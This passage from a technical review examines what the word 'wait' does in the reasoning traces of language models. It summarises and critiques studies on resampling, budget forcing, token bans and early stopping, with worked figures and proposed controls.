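| A change of method | "Wait, completing the square gets messy. I'll factor instead." | x = 7, 20% | x = 7, 22% |
| A check that confirms | "Wait, is 6 × 7 really 42? Yes, it is." | 42, 97% | 42, 98% |
| A habit of phrasing | "Wait, so now I add the two areas." | 12, 60% | 12, 60% |

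Only the correction changes the leading answer straight away. The new answer can be worse than the old one, so the experimenter has to check which is right.

Immediate answers don't always reveal a change of method, such as the switch to decimal in the problem about binary digits, which they didn't show. Detecting such a change requires resampling from before and after the passage.

If the answer stays the same after a "wait", the model may have checked the answer and confirmed it, or the "wait" may be only a habit of phrasing. To tell these apart, an experimenter can change a number earlier in the trace and keep the check unchanged. If the model follows the check and still gives the right answer, the check can affect the answer. If the answer follows the changed number, the check had little influence.

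The probability of an answer can also drift over any stretch of text. Measuring it before and after passages of similar length without a "wait" gives a baseline.

### "Rethink" and "recall"

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, sorted each "wait" by its position relative to the largest rise in the probability of the right answer. They cut each trace at many points, asked the model for the answer at each one, and multiplied the probabilities of the right answer's digits. At each cut, they subtracted the average of the four preceding values from the average of the four following ones. If those averages are 0.06 and 0.95, the difference is 0.89. The probability jump is the position with the largest difference.

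A "wait" before the jump is a rethink "wait", often in phrases such as "Wait, but actually", and one after the jump is a recall "wait", as in "Wait, but let me double-check". These labels depend only on position, although their names suggest different functions. A rethink "wait" can be just a habit of phrasing, and a recall "wait" can lead the model to temporarily abandon the right answer.

Hwang and colleagues compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000 traces. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but each was about a quarter as likely as one from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to be followed by a jump of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. The models wrote similar numbers of recall "waits" but placed them differently around the jump. In traces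 that ended in a wrong answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote more "waits" than s1.1-32B.

When more "waits" precede a single jump, a smaller share of them automatically come shortly before it. But having 1.5 times as many would alone reduce that share to about two thirds of its original size, not a quarter. The small dataset therefore seems to have been better at teaching s1.1-32B to write "wait" than at teaching it when to do so. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. To show that the word causes the rises, they would also need to know how often such a rise follows a randomly chosen position before the jump.

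Hwang and colleagues also measured the probability of each token at the start of a paragraph. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. "Therefore" averaged 4.1% in right traces and 1.6% in wrong ones. They suggest that the model uses "wait" to steer faulty traces back towards the right answer. The figures would also look like this if hard questions caused both more "waits" and more errors.

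Such a pattern can help choose among responses, whatever causes it. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and discarded the 20% in which tokens typical of right answers were least probable relative to tokens typical of wrong ones. For QwQ-32B, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary majority vote. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, and there was no difference for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

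### Accuracy with and without a shift

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) made the largest comparison of traces with and without a change of course. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. They sampled 1,043,200 traces across many checkpoints and four temperatures.

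A trace counted as containing a reasoning shift only if it contained a cue such as "wait", "actually" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its plan. Uncertain cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, although pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. Breaking the results down by task considerably changes what these two accuracy figures mean.

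| Task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.65% | 16.44% | 2.57% |

About 83% of the traces with a shift are attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. If the traces without a shift had the same mix of tasks, their accuracy would be about 5.2%, not 16.44%, so roughly four fifths of the accuracy gap comes from the difference in task mix. In crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often than those without one.

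Math problems still differ in difficulty, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for this with a regression that in effect compares traces for the same problem.

| Model and task | Raw difference with a shift, in points | Difference after controlling for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.6 | −5.3 |
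| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |

Difficulty accounts for more than half of each raw gap in mathematics, but not all of it. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because errors earlier in a run can prompt the model to change course.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem 1,000 times and makes an early error in 200 runs. It changes course in 100 of those runs and reaches the right answer in 40 of them. In the other 100, it doesn't change course and reaches the right answer in 10. The model never changes course in the 800 runs without an early error, and 720 of them end in the right answer. Accuracy is then 40% when the model changes course and 81% when it doesn't, even though changing course made recovery from an early error four times as likely. Only an experiment that starts from the same partial trace can separate the effect of changing course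 from the effect of the error before it.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also defined a stricter "Aha!" event. At every earlier checkpoint, the model must have almost always failed the problem and rarely shifted. At the current checkpoint, its traces with a shift must be more accurate than its traces overall. Such events were very rare, partly because the definition excludes a model that regularly corrects itself. With only eight traces per problem, one lucky trace can also produce a large gain. In one example, the model had to minimize a sum of fractions, found that its approach gave infinity, switched to a standard inequality, and correctly answered 64. The other seven traces were wrong, so the recorded gain was 87.5 points (100% accuracy with a shift, compared with 12.5% overall).

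### How far the result applies to reasoning models

The three trained models are a poor test of "wait" in reasoning models. In the count of 120 models, Qwen2.5 models seldom used the word, and reinforcement learning rarely introduced it. The prompts also included instructions to reconsider. For crosswords, the instruction was to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if the model's solution failed a check.

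D'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the same problems, but they report R1's results inconsistently. In their main text, R1 shifts in 0.00 to 0.25% of its MATH-500 traces, while their summary table gives 4.96%. The appendix supports the higher figure, with 188 to 207 shifts per 4,000 traces at each temperature, or 4.7 to 5.2%. Across the four temperatures in the summary table, the shifts total 793 in 16,000 traces, or 4.96%.

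R1 was right in 20.4% of traces with a shift and 54.3% of those without. Both figures are strangely low for these problems. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured 98.4% accuracy for a later version of R1, which wrote an average of 2,241 tokens before first proposing an answer. The prompt in *The Illusion of Insight* set a limit of 750 tokens. R1 probably had too little room to work as it usually does, so neither its rate of shifts nor its accuracy after them is strong evidence of its normal behaviour.

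### The forced second pass

In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the models again after the first response, using the same settings and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the answers that were wrong or right in the first pass.

| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
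|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 (23%) | 23,500 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.70% | 10.15% | 5,380 (7%) | 5,004 (62%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 2,156 (34%) | 1,309 (17%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 27,106 (22%) | 36,439 (37%) |

Qwen2.5-1.5B made a large gain of 8.4 points in mathematics, even though it lost right answers at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because about two thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it had more answers to fix than to lose. Qwen2.5-7B was better at keeping its right answers. Llama lost right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones, so reconsidering made it less accurate.

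The experiment has no neutral control, so the gain can't be attributed to "wait" itself. The added text also tells the model to think step by step, which can help on its own, and the second pass gives the model another allowance of tokens. A neutral control would be a second pass with the same allowance and a sentence such as "Continue and think this through step by step." D'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried three other cues, such as "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", and got similar results, but each of those also mentioned a possible error.

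The gain in mathematics was 15.4 points for the 20% of first responses with the highest entropy and 5.8 points for the rest. This may mean that reconsidering helps most when a model is uncertain. Part of the difference could also be regression to the mean, because an unusually high entropy can reflect an unlucky run, and the next attempt would tend to go better with any prompt.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answers were right 3.95% of the time when the first response contained a shift and 20.42% of the time when it didn't, an even larger gap than for first answers. A shift in the first response is unlikely to cause a failure in the second, so the gap mostly reflects which tasks and problems led to shifts.

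### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues followed the answer within each trace instead of comparing different traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that proposed an answer and a program to check whether each proposal was right. They call the text between two consecutive proposals a reflection.

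More than 90% of reflections ended in the same answer or in another correct one, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first proposed answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models repaired errors, because most first answers were already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that became right, minus any right answers that became wrong. The next table shows this net share for two of the models.

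| Problems | R1-0528, first → final accuracy | Errors repaired, net | Qwen3-8B, first → final accuracy | Errors repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67% | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19% | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3% | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4% | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2% |

Both models apparently corrected two thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500 but hardly any on AIME. Reflection therefore seems to help mainly when a model has slipped on a problem it can solve.

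The figure for MATH-500 may be too high. Human annotators accepted 94% of the proposals that the language model marked. If the model marked an intermediate result as a first answer, the real answer would later look like a repair. A 6% error rate could produce much of a gap of 3 to 5 points.

Stopping the model early partly tests whether further reasoning improves the answer. When a small detector ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first proposed answer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, and the average over the five sets fell by 3.8 points. The later text therefore had some value, unless the detector often stopped the model too soon. Allowing more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

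*The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a way to locate the first answer without running a second model. It splits the trace at "Wait", "But" and blank lines, then takes the first piece that contains the final answer. This shows how much text the model wrote after reaching its conclusion, but it can't reveal corrections because it ignores every answer the model later abandoned.

These results don't cover a "wait" that comes before the model's first proposed answer, because Kang and colleagues count all the text up to that point as part of the first try. A model can write the word many times, and correct itself, in that text. The passages they count as reflections also don't have to contain "wait".

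Their training experiments help explain why developers' models keep confirming answers. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first to the sixth proposed answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same in each dataset. Models trained on traces with six proposals were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. They also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100%. Training on more corrections did not make the models better at fixing wrong answers, and they fixed only about 4 to 6% of them at the next proposal. Confirming text can therefore be useful in training even if it rarely changes an answer when the model writes it.

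### Decorative steps

An unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used the text at all. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the numbers in individual sentences by up to 3, or deleting a sentence if it had no numbers. They then asked for an immediate answer and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed.

They made this comparison twice. The first time, they left the preceding text intact, which tests whether the answer needs the sentence. The second time, they also altered the numbers in all the preceding text, which tests whether the sentence can support the answer largely by itself. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

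TTS = ½ (|Δ intact| + |Δ altered|)

Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it isn't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The check made little difference with the earlier text intact, but it could have helped the model reach the same answer despite earlier errors.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning an average effect of at most half a percentage point. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks.

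In one problem, a model was finding the side of an octagon and had already reached 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places, which again gave 4.14. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. The model would have given the same answer even if the numbers in the check had been wrong, so the check only looked like verification.

The score is informative about checks of this kind, but it can miss other uses of "wait". The score relies on immediate answers, so a sentence that only proposes a new method can score near zero. A step can also score near zero if its information appears in another step, even if removing both would change the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe, not a definitive test.

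Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the scores identify text the model doesn't need when it answers. The model may still have needed that text to reach the answer, since the text was in the context when it wrote the remaining steps.

A model can correctly check its earlier text and still give the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where this happened and the earlier text contained errors. Steering the activations at the check made the model answer correctly in up to about 51% of them, which means the text in those cases already contained what the model needed.

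### Changes of belief

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's answer that its text may not show. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations, and tracked the predictions through reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

On easy MMLU questions that mainly require recall, the probes could read the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. The models kept generating text after their answer was settled, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU with similar accuracy. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it cut token use by up to 30%, so more of that reasoning seems to have been necessary.

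However, backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's belief. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these expressions reflect real uncertainty rather than a learned performance. The finding concerns whole responses. It doesn't establish that the belief changed at the "wait", that the word caused the change, or that the new belief was right.

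### How these findings can all be true

The studies count different things, and one invented set of 100 responses can reproduce their main patterns. In each of 70 responses to easy questions, the model reaches the right answer immediately, repeats it three times and never writes "wait". In each of 30 responses to hard questions, it writes "wait" eight times, once just before changing its answer. After its first answer, it proposes an answer four more times, including the changed one. Half of these 30 responses end with the right answer.

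| Measurement | Result in the invented set |
|---|---|
| Responses with "wait" that also contain a change of answer | 30 of 30 |
| "Waits" that don't come just before the change | 210 of 240 |
| Reflections that keep the same answer | 300 of 330 |
| Accuracy with "wait" | 50% |
| Accuracy without "wait" | 100% |

The first row corresponds to the finding of Boppana and colleagues. The second allows for many of the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found, and the third resembles the confirming reflections in Kang and colleagues' traces. The last two rows show the gap that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured, but in this example the gap comes only from the difficulty of the questions.

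D'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning, while Boppana and colleagues say that shifts track uncertainty. These observations are nearly the same, but the two groups disagree about whether changing course helps. The table is compatible with either view. For the 15 hard questions that the model got right, the correct answers might all have depended on the "wait" before the change, or the model might have changed its answer in the same way without the word.

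## Adding and removing "wait" during generation

An experimenter can test the effect of "Wait" more directly by changing how often it appears. One method adds the word where the model would have stopped reasoning. Another sets the probability of "Wait" and similar words to zero throughout the trace. Both methods also change the trace's length, so accuracy can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to reconsideration.

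### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing as a way to control how long a model reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. To lengthen the resulting model's traces, they used this procedure:

1. Let the model reason until it is about to write the end-of-thinking token, which separates the trace from the final answer.
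2. Block that token and write "Wait" instead.
3. Let the model continue until it is about to stop again.
4. Repeat a set number of times, then let the model finish and answer.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" describes shortening a model's reasoning trace by inserting the end-of-thinking token early, and lengthening it by adding "Wait" when the model is about to stop. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

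They also compared "Wait" with other words. The table gives accuracy in percent when they blocked the first two attempts to stop.

| Text added after each block | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block, the model stops normally | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

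With more repeats of "wait", accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 56.7%, the method's best-known result. Accuracy levelled off at about six repeats, and blocking too many of the model's attempts to stop could send it into a loop.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% means 17 correct answers instead of 15. The model solved one more problem (3.3 points) with "Wait" than with "Hmm", and the two tied on the other two test sets. Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval from −13.3 to +20.0 points for another 3.3-point difference on AIME, between models trained on two different training sets.

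Forcing the model to continue without adding a word led to lower scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond than adding any of the three words. A forced continuation therefore seems to work better when it starts with a suitable word. But all three words introduce a second look or another approach, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a neutral word such as "Next" would have worked as well.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also casts doubt on the curve showing s1's accuracy rising with trace length. Most, if not all, of the rise comes from cutting traces short. A model stopped mid-calculation does badly, and it improves as the limit moves closer to its natural stopping point. Adding "Wait" to extend traces beyond that point gave inconsistent results, with accuracy rising at the fourth "Wait" and falling at the fifth.

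In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* (ICLR, April 2026), Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul re-examined budget forcing by testing whether it carries over to other model families, works in models without reasoning training, and works with keywords other than "Wait". They report that it helps in some cases but not others, so the s1 result is not a general rule. Tsui's ordinary models gained a lot from an appended "Wait", but only on texts that always contained an error.

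### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended the traces much further. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on R1's traces. On GSM8K, the smallest was 82.2% accurate with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. It similarly rose and then fell for the other models and benchmarks.

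The last figure is for a model that has written about 40 times as much as it normally would, so it is little guide to the effect of one or two extra "waits", which is where the gain occurred. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which uses extra tokens but leaves the answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which makes a right answer wrong. A drop of 17 points has to include a lot of harmful overthinking.

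Ghosal and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall by a wider spread of answers. In their simplified model, an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers and the reward both follow bell curves, whose centres are a distance D apart. With variances σₘ² for the model's answers and σᵣ² for the reward, the expected reward is

E = exp(−D² / 2s) / √(2πs), where s = σₘ² + σᵣ²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the expected reward is highest when s = D². If D = 2 and σᵣ² = 1, the expected reward is 0.072 when σₘ² is 0.25, 0.121 when it is 3, and 0.074 when it is 24. At first, a wider spread covers more of the region around the right answer, but past the maximum it mostly adds answers that are far away.

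On this account, the early gain is largely an illusion, because the model's answers vary more but its reasoning is no better. However, the formula holds D fixed, which rules out the possibility that further thinking moves the answers closer to the right one. Answers to maths problems also don't earn partial credit for being close.

Ghosal and colleagues' results also count against the account. When they used 16,000 tokens per question on separate short traces and took a majority vote, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K was 10.1 points above normal, or about 92.3%. So the right answer was already the most common one for about 92% of the questions. For those questions, a wider spread that keeps the answers in the same order of frequency can only lower accuracy. For the remaining 7.7%, it can raise the right answer's probability to at most one half, which adds no more than 3.9 points overall.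 The measured gain was 5.1 points, so some of it probably came from better answers.

The entropy measurements are also hard to interpret. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 with normal traces to 3.0 with the longest ones, where accuracy was 78.3%. If this were the entropy of the final answers, each problem would need more than 1,000 different wrong answers to reach 3.0, even if entropy was measured in bits. The measure probably counts differently worded responses as different answers.

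The practical advice is better supported than the explanation. On GSM8K, majority voting over short traces beat a single forced trace by about 22 points at the same budget of 16,000 tokens, but this doesn't settle whether sequential reasoning is worse in general. *The Sequential Edge* compares independent attempts with attempts that build on earlier ones, at equal computation, in five open models, and finds that building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of the configurations. However, those chains refine a complete attempt, which is different from repeatedly preventing a trace from ending.

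The decline may also be avoidable. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) accept that forcing a model to think longer can make it less accurate and unstable, but their method, Min-Seek, keeps accuracy stable over a wide range of induced thoughts. If the decline depends on how the experimenter extends the trace, length alone can't be its cause.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, used a method called NoWait to ban words such as "wait" during generation. They based their list of 17 banned words on those that appeared frequently in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025.

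Four of the 17 words are interjections: "wait", "hmm", "ah" and "oh". Another four concern checking: "verify", "check", "double-check" and "again". Six introduce a contrast or a different option: "however", "but", "other", "another", "alternative" and "alternatively". The last three are "maybe", "any" and "now".

For each model, they searched the vocabulary for every token that contained one of these words, so that the ban covered all spellings. They then removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". Without this step, the ban could also block common words such as "know", which contains "now", and "against", which contains "again".

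During generation, the logits of the banned tokens are set to a large negative number, which makes their probabilities practically zero. The softmax then rescales the other tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 1, as in top-k truncation.

Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.60, "But" 0.20, "So" 0.15 and "Let" 0.05. Banning the first two raises "So" to 0.75 and "Let" to 0.25. The ban has little effect where the model was unlikely to write a marker, but where a marker was nearly certain, the model has to continue with a token it would almost never have chosen.

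The table shows some of the results.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, normal → banned, % | Average tokens, normal → banned |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3 → 95.5 | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14,987 → 12,930 |
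| Kimi-VL, visual reasoning (EMMA-mini) | 34.8 → 27.5 | 5,734 → 2,269 |

The savings are large and consistent, but the small gains in accuracy are weak evidence. With five runs of 30 AIME problems, a difference of 2 points is three of 150 attempts. Wang, Feng and colleagues also counted every trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, so a ban that shortens traces can raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

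Accuracy fell much more in the smaller Qwen3 models, by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models learned to reason from a stronger model's output, while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement learning. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that models trained on another model's output depend on these words to keep their reasoning in order. The difference in size could also explain the larger drop.

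Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, repeated the ban with three Qwen3 models, and all three scored lower. Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1% to 55.6% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-32B, which the original study had found to be stable, fell from 69.0% to 65.8% on OlympiadBench. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 32B model lost 1.4 points, slightly more than the 14B model's 1.2. These results didn't show the gap between the two kinds of training, but they support the general warning that suppressing these words can damage reasoning, mostly on harder problems.

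### What a ban leaves in place

A model can reconsider without using any of the banned words. It can write "actually", "hold on" or "let me recompute", which aren't on the list, or just write the corrected line. Wang, Feng and colleagues say that their method does not prohibit self-reflection. In one of their examples, an algebra problem, the ban removed repetition and left a useful check. Without the ban, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it solved the problem, discarded a false root and checked the solution in both original equations.

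If banning "wait" doesn't lower accuracy, the model may not have needed to reconsider, or it may have reconsidered using different words. A better test is to insert a known error into the reasoning trace and count how often the model corrects it, in any wording, with and without the ban.

A shorter trace with the same answer isn't always better reasoning either. In another example, a model was asked how a pendulum's energy changes in a video. Normally, it discussed the physics for 2,119 tokens and chose "keep same". Under the ban, it made the same choice in 445 tokens, but the printed excerpt only describes the video, without discussing the energy. Wang, Feng and colleagues present this as more direct reasoning, but it could equally be a guess.

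A loss of accuracy is just as ambiguous, because the banned words include "now", "any", "other" and "but", which a model needs for ordinary explanations. Banning an equal number of common words that don't mark reconsideration would show how much any such ban lowers accuracy.

A model that uses fewer tokens may be reaching the answer sooner or only stopping sooner. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) examines this by comparing paired runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths on GPQA Diamond. The same design could be used to test a token ban. An experimenter could cut traces generated with and without the ban at 2,000 tokens and have the model answer from each. If the answers are right equally often, the ban hasn't made those 2,000 tokens any more productive.

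### Telling useful "waits" from wasteful ones

A ban treats every "wait" alike. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, try to separate them by how probable each one was, compared with the rest of the response. For a token with log probability ℓₜ, they compute

NormLPₜ = (ℓₜ − mean of ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

A positive value means the token's log probability was above the response's average. TokenProbe, also the name of their method, is the share of tokens with a positive value. They examined four "waits" in one trace.

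| Position of "wait" | NormLP | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| Token 54 | +0.47 | Finds a misreading of the problem |
| Token 103 | +0.22 | Mild self-correction |
| Token 575 | −3.87 | Confusion and hesitation |
| Token 1,273 | −4.13 | Questions a confirmed step again, at a cost of 700 tokens |

If the mean log probability in this trace were −0.3 and the standard deviation 0.6, the early "waits" would have had probabilities of 0.98 and 0.85, and the late ones 0.07 and 0.06. The late ones would then be rare samples at points where the model usually continued differently.

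Four tokens from one trace can't establish a rule. Position and probability also change together, so it isn't clear which matters. Huang, Xu and colleagues had also described improbable "waits" as useful starts of new reasoning. Resampling from just before each "wait", with and without the word, would show whether the improbable ones waste tokens.

Zeng and colleagues then changed the reinforcement learning of several small models. The training protects stretches of text with high NormLP and penalizes the rest once a response runs too long. One version cut Qwen-8B's average response by 76%, from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses became 64% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1%.

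The evaluation stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the untrained Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME. Many of its responses must have hit the limit, which favors any model that writes less. The training also acts on all kinds of tokens, so its success doesn't show that late "waits" in particular are wasteful.

### Stopping at a marker

Xiang and colleagues use the marker as a cue to ask whether the model can stop. In traces by Qwen3-32B, they located the earliest point at which the model could already give the right answer. Markers such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" often came soon after it. Their method, DTSR, works as follows:

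1. Let the model reason until a marker appears, ignoring markers within 64 tokens of the last check.
2. Give the model the question and the trace so far in a separate prompt, and ask for a score from 0 to 100 for whether the reasoning is sufficient.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, insert the end-of-thinking token and let the model answer.
4. Otherwise, continue the trace from the marker.

They set the threshold to 100. Their printed algorithm requires a score above the threshold, but no score can exceed 100, so the code presumably accepts a score equal to it.

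The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | Normal | Words banned | Stop when sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% (6,510) | 79.1% (4,832) | 81.0% (4,428) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% (5,761) | 83.2% (4,584) | 84.8% (3,748) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% (5,638) | 83.3% (4,285) | 84.6% (4,010) |

Stopping at a sufficient marker saved more tokens than the ban and reduced accuracy less. It also shortened the time per problem on MATH-500 from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds, so the checks saved more time than they took. These results fit the finding by Kang and colleagues that text after the first proposed answer rarely changes it. They don't show that the markers are good places to check, which would require the same number of checks at random positions to do worse.

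### When the end-of-thinking token doesn't end the thinking

DTSR assumes that the model stops reasoning after an inserted end-of-thinking token, as do many experiments that cut a trace and ask for an answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* that some models keep reasoning in the part of the response meant for the answer and later write the token again.

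They tested two early-stopping methods. DEER generates a trial answer when "Wait" appears and stops if the model's confidence in it is high. DynaSoR generates answers at regular intervals and stops when they agree. The table shows how often a second end-of-thinking token appeared, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
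| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, a second token appeared in about 40% of the cases where early stopping had removed more than 90% of the trace, but never when the model had ended its reasoning by itself.

The text before the second token looks like ordinary reasoning. On AIME, with the same model and method, it had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 "waits", while the text after the token had 463 tokens and none. The text before the token tended to be longer when the early stop had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67.

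Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted token has too little influence on later tokens. The attention mechanism gives every earlier token a score that sets how much it influences the next one. Adding a constant to the inserted token's score reduced the problem, but doing the same for other nearby tokens didn't. Among 99 MATH-500 responses that had continued reasoning, the share with a second token fell from 100% to 19.2%, and the average length after the inserted token fell from 1,678 to 777 tokens.

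Accuracy in those 99 cases also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that the extra reasoning had helped. Some of an early-stopping method's accuracy can therefore come from reasoning that the method was supposed to prevent. Evaluations of such methods should count all the tokens up to the end of the response. To get an immediate answer, researchers should read it from the next-token distribution or allow only a few tokens.

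### Choosing an operation and its control

Each row below pairs an operation with the comparison that it needs.

| Operation | What it tests | Control | What a gain over the control would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append "Wait" at the end of the reasoning | Whether the word leads to useful further work | A neutral word such as "Next", with the same number of extra tokens | The word helps beyond the extra length |
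| Append "Wait" repeatedly | Whether one long trace is a good use of tokens | Fresh samples with the same total tokens and a majority vote | Extending a trace is better than starting again |
| Ban the markers | Whether the model does better without these words | A ban on equally common words that don't mark reconsideration, at matched length | The markers were leading the model astray |
| Remove only improbable or late markers | Whether those markers are the wasteful ones | Removal of the same number of markers at random | The rule picks out markers that do harm |
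| Check at a marker and stop if the reasoning suffices | Whether a marker is a good place to stop | The same number of checks at random positions | Markers indicate when the reasoning is complete |

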